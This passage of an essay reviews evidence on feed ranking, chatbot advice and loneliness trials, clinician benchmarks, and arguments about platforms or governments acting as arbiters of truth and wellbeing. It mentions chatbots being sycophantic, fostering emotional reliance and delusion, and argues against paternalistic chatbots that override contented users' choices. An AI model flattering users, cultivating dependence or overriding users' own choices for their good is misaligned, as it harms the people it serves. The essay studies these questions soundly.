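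Wellbeing did not detectably change. The margin of error was about 0.04 standard deviations either way, so a large average effect is unlikely. But the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers. Rearranging so little reading would probably not change how rested people felt in the morning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the same systems would affect wellbeing if a platform used them everywhere.

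The experience index combined four questions about the past two weeks on each platform. Participants reported whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Stray and colleagues describe the drop in the index as a rise in reports of negative experiences, though it would also fall if people reported fewer good ones. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the drop. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it hadn't tested the systems enough with users, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

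Add News had both the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the largest fall in the experience index. A company would have to decide how much unpleasantness a small gain in goodwill between parties is worth, and it couldn't settle that from the experiment's results or from engagement. Under the five systems taken together, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a company that judged by minutes would have called the same changes a success on X and a failure on Facebook and Reddit.

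Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, and about 53% of the sample completed at least one survey after the changes began. The dropout rate was similar in every group, so dropout is less likely to have caused the differences between them.

### Leaving a platform, or hiding its worst posts

Other researchers have paid people to leave social media. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections gained 0.09 standard deviations in subjective wellbeing. A similar experiment before the 2020 election found a gain of about 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, these gains would be between one and two points.

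These effects are small, but larger than any average effect that is plausible given the ranking experiment. We'd expect this, since quitting removes everything at once, including the time people spend, the arguments, the comparisons with other people and the contact with friends, so deactivation experiments can't show which of these did the harm. Participants also knew they had quit, which may have influenced their answers.

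Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Their experiment involved 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. For six weeks, a browser extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. In another group, the extension hid a similar share of posts at random. This had no effect, so a shorter feed alone didn't explain the worse symptoms.

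The researchers think that hiding toxic posts cut people off from one another. A friend's angry post about a local election may be unpleasant to read, but hiding it also hides news of the friend. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friends.

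This is one fairly small experiment, and the ranking study doesn't obviously agree with it. Several of the same researchers worked on both, and the system that moved toxic posts down the feed had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Moving a post down is milder than hiding it, however, and a questionnaire about feeling cheerful and rested may miss some symptoms of anxiety. At the least, a company shouldn't assume that a post raters call toxic harms the person who reads it, or that removing it will help. (There may be other good reasons to remove it, such as protecting the people it attacks.)

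### Trials of chatbots

People seem to follow personal advice from chatbots without much lasting benefit to their wellbeing. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people representative of the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. But their wellbeing showed no lasting improvement over that of people who had only had a casual conversation. A company that measured success by whether users followed the advice would have missed this lack of lasting benefit.

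People may also overstate how much a chatbot influences them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. This may not hold for health advice, which people might take more seriously than advice about charity.

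Dependence is harder to study because it develops over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran trials with about 3,500 people. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise the results, the adjustment had some effect on how attached people became. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

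Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran a trial focused on personalisation, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. All three groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people's attitudes would have changed without one. The researchers had also noticed the model making conversations more emotional in a two-day pilot and rewrote its instructions to prevent this, so products designed with less care might have stronger effects.

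*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the best-known trial on loneliness, run by OpenAI and MIT. The trial compared text with a neutral voice and a more engaging one, and it also compared personal conversations with other kinds. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use separately. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, saw others less and were more dependent on it, although these associations were small.

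Participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more, so the trial doesn't establish that long conversations make people lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that the trial had no control group, so changes in loneliness may have reflected trends in the wider population. To find out whether two hours a day is bad for lonely users, a company could set a daily limit for a random half of volunteers and later ask all of them how often they see their friends.

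Some chatbots help people. The economist Manuela Angelucci and colleagues tested an AI-powered mental health app in Mexico. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, it improved symptoms of anxiety and depression among distressed women by 0.29 standard deviations at six months. Participants used the app heavily in the first month and much less afterwards, which a company tracking engagement would have seen as a decline. But they kept up the practices the app had taught them, and the benefits lasted.

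### Clinicians and benchmarks

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, rated the model's responses and gave advice. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

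The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If each had approved half the responses, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is "moderate" agreement on the usual scale. So even trained professionals, judging one reply at a time in the situations they know best, disagreed about roughly a quarter of the replies.

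OpenAI also built automated tests with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. On emotional reliance, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50% with the previous GPT-5 to 97% with the new one. This result is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to score it. Unacceptable responses fell by 94% on this test, while the clinicians found a 42% reduction. The two figures come from different conversations and different comparison models, but the gap is a reason to trust the clinicians' figure more.

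The tests also assume an account of wellbeing. OpenAI's guide treats it as a warning sign when someone seems attached only to the model and neglects other people, their duties or their own wellbeing. In one of its examples, a user prefers talking to AI than to people, and the model answers that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace it. This account is closest to an objective list on which human company is good for people even if they would rather do without it. OpenAI wrote that list and had clinicians review it. Hardly anyone would object if the user were in a psychotic episode, but a contented recluse might reasonably object to the same treatment.

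Cheng and colleagues built another benchmark, which compares chatbots' advice with advice from a crowd of people, and found the chatbots more sycophantic. The standard here comes from people who answer strangers' questions and have no special authority on how to live. The experts in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred the chatbots to the crowd's favourite answers, so chatbots can look better or worse than people depending on who judges. Those experts also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, whereas OpenAI's clinicians preferred the updated GPT-5. Both groups may be right, because the experts judged everyday advice and the clinicians judged conversations with people in crisis.

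### Bad replies and bad habits

Some harm comes from a single item. If a chatbot gives a suicidal person instructions for ending their life, that reply is dangerous whatever came before it, and a developer can train the model to refuse. Other harm comes from a pattern in which no single item is objectionable. The lonely user may enjoy each evening with the chatbot, and a moderator who read every message might find nothing to remove. Anderson and colleagues note that families of people who became delusional while using chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal, and rarely mention a single catastrophic reply.

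Tests that score one response at a time will miss such patterns. OpenAI began to address part of the problem in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a harmless-looking request can mean something different if the user showed signs of distress in an earlier conversation. A separate model now writes short notes about such signs, and ChatGPT can use the notes for a limited time when there is a serious risk. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases where the user might harm others.

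These notes cover emergencies but not the gradual loss of a social life. To detect that loss, a company would have to track users' behavior over months, including how often they see other people, and many users would object to this even if the company meant well. A simpler option is to respond to a pattern of use without judging whether it is harmful. For example, ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, which inconveniences contented users only slightly.

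### Averages and the vulnerable few

Trials usually report average effects, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a new ranking system lowered wellbeing by a full standard deviation for 1% of users and did nothing to the rest. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. An experiment with the same design would need roughly 28 times as many participants to detect the change reliably.

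The most severe cases are rarer still. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The lower rate would mean one or two people in a trial the size of Luettgau and colleagues', but 70,000 among 100 million weekly users. These figures don't show how many people the chatbot harmed, since many would have been ill without it, and some may have got help because of it. Reports from families can describe in detail how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens.

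A company could look for vulnerable users and treat them differently, but as with misinformation, when cases are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If a classifier caught 95% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and correctly passed 95% of everyone else, only about 1 in 75 of the people it flagged would have those signs. It would be reasonable to offer all 75 a helpline number, but not to lock them out of their accounts or alert their families.

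## The case against a single arbiter, and the slippery-slope argument

People question a platform's right to delete their posts as false, or a minister's right to order them to publish a correction, though few would question a company's right to offer them a helpline number they didn't need. They usually have two arguments in mind, which need different evidence. The direct argument is that a body with the final word on what is true does harm as soon as it has that power. The slippery-slope argument is that a limited power might do good but won't stay limited.

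### The direct argument

The direct argument has four premises:

1. Any arbiter will sometimes be wrong.
2. If its verdicts are final, they suppress the criticism that would have exposed its mistakes.
3. Because the verdicts matter so much, governments, companies and factions will try to control whoever gives them.
4. People whom the arbiter overrules will stop trusting it, even when it is right.

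The claims about error and criticism come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are treating their own certainty as absolute certainty, and that even the best people do this. His example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered wiser and more humane than almost anyone of his time. Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would break up society. If Mill is right, choosing a wise and well-meaning arbiter isn't enough of a safeguard.

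Mill argued that we are entitled to act on a belief when everyone has been free to refute it and nobody has managed to. He was answering the objection that governments raise taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, so they should be able to ban falsehoods on the same basis. By this reasoning, a ministry can run a vaccination campaign on the best evidence it has, but if it also silences the vaccine's critics, it loses part of its reason for thinking that the evidence is good.

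Platforms often say they remove only falsehoods that are also harmful, which sounds like a more modest claim to authority. Mill addressed a similar position, that the state may protect certain beliefs because they are useful. He pointed out that an opinion's usefulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs as much open discussion as its truth. By the same reasoning, a moderator who removes a false claim as harmful has to be right about the harm as well as the falsehood.

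The journalist Jonathan Rauch turned similar ideas into two rules in *The Constitution of Knowledge*, excerpted in Persuasion. Under the "fallibilist rule", nobody gets the final say. A statement counts as knowledge only if someone could in principle debunk it, and only while it survives attempts to do so. Under the "empirical rule", nobody has personal authority, so a check counts only if anyone else could repeat it and get the same result. A fact-checker who publishes evidence that readers can check follows both rules. A single arbiter breaks the first rule by making its verdict final, and breaks the second if the verdict counts because of who gave it.

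Rauch still thinks that some people's checking counts for more than others'. He calls the network of scientists, journalists, lawyers and others who follow these rules the reality-based community, and considers it the only legitimate validator of knowledge. He acknowledges that creationists and homeopaths resent this. But somebody has to decide who is following the rules, which is difficult when the checker is a machine. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem that developers can face. To know that the posts a system flags are misinformation, they need to know that the system is reliable, but they can test its reliability only on posts they already know to be misinformation. Testing it on the most secure scientific facts, such as that the Sun is a star, doesn't help much, because people seldom argue about these in politics.

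The circle is less vicious than the paper suggests because new evidence can break it, such as when the original of a doctored photograph turns up or a clinical trial reports its results. But evidence can only do this if people are still free to point it out, which is why the paper favors many human intermediaries who contest one another's claims over a single authoritative system.

Platforms are also likely targets for capture, and a company that defers to governments isn't an independent judge, however careful its staff are. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* argues that platforms borrow authority from states and experts, and defer to a government according to how powerful they think it is. They have threatened to leave Pakistan over regulation but only objected in Australia, while in China they must comply. The essay also argues that Facebook went further than the law required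 in India by removing posts about Kashmiri freedom that the constitution protected but the ruling party disliked.

The premise about trust has the least direct evidence. Many Americans think fact-checkers are biased, but that doesn't show that being overruled made them think so. Some groups also have older reasons for distrust. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* mentions African Americans who distrusted advice to take the COVID-19 vaccine because medical institutions had excluded their communities and experimented on them. Removing their posts would not address this reason. Interfluidity's *Consensus not censorship* argues more generally that suppressing criticism of authorities does nothing to fix the poor performance that lost them the public's trust, and may bury ideas that would have helped them improve.

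### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

Facebook tested much of this argument in early 2021. At the start of the pandemic, the company removed false claims that could lead to physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. According to Facebook's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020), it left theories about the origin of the virus to its fact-checking partners to debunk because these theories did not directly cause physical harm.

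On 8 February 2021, in an entry added to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020), the company announced that it would begin removing the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", after consulting the World Health Organization and others. On 26 May, 107 days later, it said it would stop, "in light of ongoing investigations" into the origin.

The banned claim, that the virus was man-made, was narrower than the theory that it leaked from a laboratory, since a laboratory can also leak a virus it collected from a bat. Few people distinguished the two. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the policy as a ban on suggesting that the virus had come from a laboratory, and some users who wanted to discuss an accident may have read it that way too.

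Facebook's mistake was to treat an unsettled question as settled, which is the kind of mistake Mill had in mind. Its reversal doesn't show that the virus was man-made. In August 2021 most US intelligence agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus probably had not been genetically engineered.

It is less clear that the ban suppressed the criticism that corrected it. In mid-May 2021, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation into the virus's origin. On 26 May, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* (2021), President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to redouble their efforts to find it. Facebook dropped its rule the same day. Facebook had no power over scientific journals, newspapers or the White House, so the debate continued, which is a reason not to equate one company's rule with state censorship.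 But the mistake was easy to correct because Facebook was not the only arbiter. If every large platform and publisher had used the same list of banned claims, the correction would probably have taken longer.

The episode also gives some support to the worry about capture. Facebook relied on official bodies for its certainty and gave it up when official opinion shifted. The dates don't prove that anyone pressured the company, because a sincere response to new scientific doubts could have looked the same, and outsiders had no good way to tell which it was. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users later sued the US government for allegedly pressuring platforms to restrict speech during the pandemic. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they lacked standing, so it never decided whether officials had gone too far.

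### What makes a slope slippery

Facebook had also widened its own power. It began by removing claims that could lead people to poison themselves, and within a year it was removing a claim about where a virus came from. According to the slippery-slope argument, this kind of expansion is predictable. People grant an arbiter power over obvious cases, such as bleach cures, but misinformation has no clear boundary, so there is always another case that closely resembles the last. Whoever holds the power gains by extending it, and extensions are hard to reverse. Anyone who would object to the eventual power should therefore oppose the first grant, even if that grant would be good by itself.

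In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which you might like, materially increases the chance that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. Logic textbooks often list the slippery slope as a fallacy because it is usually possible to draw a line between the first step and the last. Volokh explains that this is a weak answer, because the risk depends on whether those other people are likely to draw the line where you would. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* similarly holds that one step makes the next more likely without logically entailing it.

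Volokh shows how this can happen even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a city is considering street cameras, and 20% of its voters want none, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Because of the expense, 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against buying any cameras. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote (70% of 60%) and fails. A proposal for plain cameras passes with 56%, because 70% of the middle group votes for it too. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and a proposal to add face recognition passes with 60%, an outcome the middle group helped bring about and liked least.

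Moderation has similar costs. To remove posts promoting false cures, a platform needs classifiers, moderators, an appeals process and a list of banned claims. Once it has these, adding another claim to the list may take little extra work.

Volokh describes several other mechanisms, and at least three could affect an arbiter of misinformation. The first step may look unfair without the second. For example, a user whose false post about vaccines was removed may ask why false posts about elections stay up. A rule may also be hard to administer. Moderators who must remove harmful falsehoods but leave misleading truths alone might find it easier to remove both. And when people evade a mild rule, its supporters may prefer harsher enforcement to tolerating the evasion.

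A first step doesn't always lead to a second, though. If most people have firm views and prefer a compromise to the opposite extreme, the moderates who voted for the first step can join its original opponents to block the second. A sound slippery-slope argument therefore has to name a mechanism and give reason to think enough people would respond to it.

Anyone making a slippery-slope argument also has to weigh the risk against the benefit of the first step. Suppose a narrow removal rule would do 10 units of good, and a general power over political speech would do 200 units of harm. If the rule raises the chance of the general power from 2% to 4%, it adds 4 units of expected harm and is still worth having. If it raises the chance to 12%, it adds 20 units, which outweighs the good it does. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but two people who disagree about a rule can at least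 find out whether they disagree about the risk or the benefit.

Refusing to take the first step is also risky. The Cato Institute, which opposes top-down control of misinformation, cites a 2023 Pew Research Center poll in which 55% of Americans wanted the federal government to restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information. Support had risen 16 percentage points in five years. If platforms did nothing, voters who hold this view might support a law that goes much further than any platform's rules.

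Facebook's rule on the origin of the virus fits the prediction of drift, but it was not hard to reverse. Because the company didn't need anyone's vote, it could extend the rule easily and later reverse it with an announcement.

### Ministers as judges in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) gives this power to the government. Since October 2019, any minister has been able to order a correction to a false statement of fact if the minister thinks it is in the public interest to do so. The recipient has to comply first and can appeal afterwards, to the minister and then to the High Court. Under the Act, a statement counts as false if it is misleading, even in part.

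Ministers have mostly used the milder powers. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 January 2025* (2025) lists 134 correction orders in 82 cases. An ordinary correction order leaves the statement online, with a notice that it is false and a link to the government's account. The Act also lets ministers order people to stop communicating a statement, but in more than five years they had never done so. The POFMA Office's *Tabulation of POFMA cases and actions* (2026) attributes 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 to COVID-19.

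Other orders dealt with subjects on which the government had more to lose. According to The Straits Times' *Five years of Pofma* (2024), 11 concerned Ridout Road, where two ministers had rented large state-owned houses, and 10 concerned claims about a population of 10 million, an issue in the 2020 general election. During that campaign, senior civil servants standing in for ministers issued 20 correction orders. In March 2025 the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam received his ninth order, as The Star's *Opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam issued Pofma order* (2025) reports. He had written that the ruling party used its control over land supply and immigration to drive up land prices.

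All of these statements may have been false. A government can be right about each falsehood it corrects and still gain an advantage by choosing which ones to correct. Only ministers can start the process, so an opposition party cannot use the Act against a minister's misleading statement. CIVICUS Monitor (2026), which tracks civic freedoms, considers the government's powers under the Act excessive and finds that it has used them against activists and critics. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Singapore 2025* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the government blocked the website of East Asia Forum, a policy publication, after accusing it of failing to comply.

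Most of this supports the direct argument rather than the slippery-slope one. Ministers could have issued the election orders on the day the Act came into force, so the orders show what happens when a government gives an interested party the power to judge. The treatment of The Online Citizen, a news site critical of the government, looks more like a slope. The site received one correction order after another, and in July 2023 the government designated its website and its Facebook and X pages as "declared online locations", which must carry warnings and may not earn money. It repeated the designation in July 2025. In March 2026 it ordered a correction in the printed edition of *The Straits Times* as well. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), justified this by saying that the site had carried on despite 25 correction orders in six years. This matches the enforcement mechanism Volokh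 describes, because each measure's failure became the reason for a stronger one.

The courts don't seem to have slowed this down. According to a joint statement by MDDI and the law ministry (2026), The Online Citizen's side challenged three of the orders, apparently without success. The government has also gone beyond corrections in other cases. In March 2026, the POFMA Office announced in its *Media Centre* that prosecutors would charge a man with offences under the Act and the Penal Code.

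### Reversals in Australia and the United States

Australia considered and rejected a weaker arbiter. A bill introduced in September 2024 would have let the communications regulator set binding standards for how platforms deal with misinformation, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global turnover. It covered content that was verifiably false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to contribute to serious harm, for example to public health or an election. Satire and professional news were exempt, and the regulator could not have taken down individual posts. An earlier draft had also exempted government-authorised content, but ministers dropped this exemption after widespread criticism.

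The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it couldn't get a majority in the Senate. The withdrawal shows that a democracy can stop before taking the first step down a slippery slope. It doesn't show that the law would have led to wider censorship, since the bill's opponents had many different objections. It may also be an example of what Volokh calls the slippery-slope inefficiency, in which people reject a measure they might otherwise have accepted, because they don't trust it to stay as it is.

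On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that Meta would stop using professional fact-checkers as arbiters in the United States and adopt notes written by users. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". The comparisons with politically balanced panels described earlier suggest that bias was not the main reason Republicans' posts fared worse, but Zuckerberg may still have been right that many users no longer trusted the fact-checkers.

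Meta ended the US programme after eight years simply by announcing it, which is strong evidence that such an arrangement can be reversed. The timing also supports the worry about capture, because Donald Trump, who had long accused the company of censoring conservatives, was due to take office 13 days later. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* observes that platforms may allow speech they used to restrict when political power changes hands. A company that does this to please one government could also tighten its standards for the next.

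The Trump administration then set its own standard. In January 2025 the president signed an order in which he accused the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. In July he signed another that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete, which few people would oppose. But the order's explanation of neutrality gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour, so the government took a side in a political dispute while defining neutrality.

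The order applies only to what the government buys, so developers can sell different models to everyone else. But they may prefer to train a single model for all their customers, and then the government's definition would also affect people who never voted for that government. The order also shows that a power to define truth will pass to people its creators disagree with. Anyone who would trust either the Biden or the Trump administration with this power has to ask whether they would also trust the other.

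### Courts and advertising regulators

Judging falsehood does not always lead to control over opinion. Courts and advertising regulators have long done it without becoming general arbiters of truth. Judges and juries have decided for centuries whether damaging statements about people are true. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against deceptive advertising since the first half of the twentieth century, and other countries have similar bodies.

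Defamation courts and the Federal Trade Commission have narrow powers. A defamation court can act only when someone sues over a statement that harmed their own reputation, so judges can't choose which falsehoods to pursue. Both sides present evidence, the court explains its decision, and the loser can usually appeal. The FTC does choose its cases, but it deals with commercial practices, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. In both systems, people remain free to argue in public that the decision was wrong. Mill thought we need that freedom before we can rely on a judgment.

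Some of these limits exist because judges took a slippery slope seriously. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. In the leading opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that the same reasoning would let the government draw up a list of subjects on which false statements were punishable, with no clear limit. Congress responded with a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit. Volokh would expect this, because a firm right can make modest regulation easier to pass when people who fear the next step know that the courts will block it.

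But how well the courts work as a safeguard depends on their independence and the law they apply. Politicians in several countries, including Singapore, have won ruinous defamation damages against their opponents.

Platforms also could not easily adopt the same safeguards. A libel case can take years, while Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 under all its rules, not just those on misinformation. It later estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. No company could hold a hearing for each removal. But it could give reasons and a proper appeal in the few cases where it proposes to remove a claim from the whole platform, as Facebook did with a claim about the origin of COVID-19. Each of those decisions affects everyone who wants to discuss the subject.

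### Whether a platform can decline to judge

Platform executives often say they don't want to be arbiters of truth. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, calls this a deflection in *Who has the power to define the truth?* She doesn't want them to be arbiters either, but she points out that they already decide what billions of people see by choosing what to amplify, label, demote and remove. "There is no neutral", she says, and a platform that does nothing about falsehoods rewards whoever is best at exploiting its ranking system.

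DiResta is right that a company has to choose a standard and answer for its effects. If its feed promotes a fabricated story because the story gets a lot of clicks, the company can't excuse itself by saying that it never judged whether the story was true. But it doesn't follow that the standard has to include a verdict on each claim. A feed that shows friends' posts in order of time also favours some posts over others, yet its owner doesn't need a view on vaccines to run it, and nobody has to persuade the owner in order to be heard.

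A company that wants to act on such verdicts can label a post instead of removing it. DiResta and the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who disagree about much else, both accept that labelling differs from removal. The difference is roughly that between acting on an opinion and preventing anyone from refuting it. Readers of a labelled post can still read the claim and decide that the label is wrong, so a mistaken label is easier to correct than a mistaken removal.

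Labels can come close to removal in practice, though. In April 2020 Rosen reported that when people saw Facebook's warning labels on COVID-19 posts, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the original content. Some of them would have scrolled past anyway, so the figure overstates the effect of the labels. But however effective the labels were, they were as effective on posts that fact-checkers had got wrong. One mistaken fact-check could also affect thousands of posts, because Facebook had labelled about 40 million posts the previous month on the basis of some 4,000 fact-checking articles, or roughly 10,000 posts for each article. Facebook also demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false. Users can't see the demotion, so they can't easily contest it.

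It also matters who writes the label and who has to display it. Singapore's correction orders leave the original post up, but they make authors publish the government's view on their own pages. When a platform places a fact-checker's note beside a post, the author doesn't have to state anyone else's view.

The argument against a single arbiter doesn't require giving up on truth, though defenders of moderation sometimes suspect that people who reject every arbiter have done so, and some may have. Mill's argument assumes that truth exists, since he objects that censors may suppress it. Rauch wants people with different viewpoints to check one another because they are discussing "only one reality". Relativism would remove the main objection to a single arbiter, which is that it can be wrong. If a claim were true whenever the authorities accepted it, Facebook couldn't have been mistaken in February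 2021 and would have had nothing to correct in May.

### An arbiter of the good life

A company that decides what is good for its users faces a similar argument against paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good is a reason for arguing or pleading with him, "but not for compelling him". By this standard, a chatbot could ask the lonely user whether she has seen her friends lately, but it shouldn't lock her out because it calculates that she would be happier without it.

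The premises of the direct argument mostly apply to wellbeing too. The company will make mistakes, since it sees only a small part of her life. If it steers everybody away from an unusual way of living, nobody finds out whether some of them would have been suited to it. The company also has a financial reason to define wellbeing to suit its product. And if she expects it to intervene whenever she admits to being lonely, she may stop admitting it.

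In one respect, the case against a single arbiter is stronger for wellbeing than for misinformation. If desire theories or hybrid theories are right, what is good for the lonely user depends partly on what she wants, whereas whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on what the person asking wants. One verdict for all users would then be wrong for some of them, even if the company got every fact right. Someone who believes in an objective list would disagree, but could still accept that people need friendship in different amounts.

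In another respect it is weaker, because many of her clicks may come from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, not the reflective one. A feed designed to hook her already interferes with her choices, so the company can't claim to respect them by leaving the feed as it is. This is a good reason to offer her a daily limit she can set and remove herself. But it doesn't entitle the company to impose a limit just because the company thinks an hour of jokes wastes her time.

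Mill made exceptions. If an officer sees someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, the officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will give way, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly. A chatbot that refuses to tell a suicidal user how to die fits this last exception, since the user is probably in no state to reflect. The exception doesn't cover a chatbot that keeps urging a contented recluse to make friends, though mentioning it once would count as a warning.

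A slippery slope could also begin with exceptions for people who can't judge for themselves. Mill extended his exception from children to whole societies he regarded as backward, and thought despotism a legitimate way to govern them if it improved them. He had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His exception therefore covered his employer's power over millions of adults, even though he warned against assuming one's own infallibility.

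A chatbot company would probably begin by intervening with users in a psychotic episode, whose incapacity hardly anyone would dispute. It would then have a classifier for signs of poor judgment, and could easily lower the threshold to include people who rely on the chatbot heavily, and later people who are just fond of it. Its financial interest would partly discourage this, because sending a lonely user back to her friends means losing two hours of her attention every evening. The company has more to gain by stretching its definition of healthy use to include two hours a day.

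## Agreement across divides in place of a verdict

When Meta dropped professional fact-checkers in the United States, it adopted a system modelled on X's Community Notes. X users write short corrections, called notes, to other people's posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. With this approach, which researchers call bridging, a company can answer false claims without anyone there ruling on what is true.

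### How a note gets published

X, then still Twitter, began testing the system in January 2021 and opened it worldwide in December 2022. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a note explaining why, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as poor sourcing. Ordinary users don't see the note at this stage. About once an hour, X's software recalculates the scores from the ratings so far. Notes that score high enough appear under the post for everyone, and most others stay in a queue marked "needs more ratings". A published note can still disappear if later ratings lower its score, until X locks the result two weeks after the note was written.

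Volunteers on X choose which posts to write notes on, and since June 2024 other users have been able to request a note. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compared 558,190 requests with the same number of notes. The requested posts averaged 4.8 million views, while the posts that volunteers wrote about averaged 2.2 million. When X showed the requests to its most successful note writers, they wrote notes on those posts sooner.

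### The model behind the score

The software predicts each rating from a few estimated quantities:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and the rater intercept, i_u, measures how much more or less generous one rater is than the rest. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on a single scale of opinion. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note intercept, i_n, measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what their generosity and their side would predict, and publication depends mainly on this number.

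The software uses only the ratings to place people on a scale, putting those who rate the same notes alike close together. In practice the scale mostly matches left and right in politics, even though nobody labels the raters as left or right.

The software looks for the values that best fit the ratings, subject to a penalty on large values. X's engineers made this penalty five times heavier for intercepts than for factors, so support that a shared viewpoint could explain mostly goes into the factor term. Suppose four raters would each give a typical note 0.5, and two of them are at +1 on the scale and two at −1:

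| Ratings of the note | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|
| All four say "helpful" | 0.5 | 0 |
| The +1 pair say "helpful", the −1 pair "not helpful" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the +1 pair have rated it, both "helpful" | 0.08 | 0.42 |

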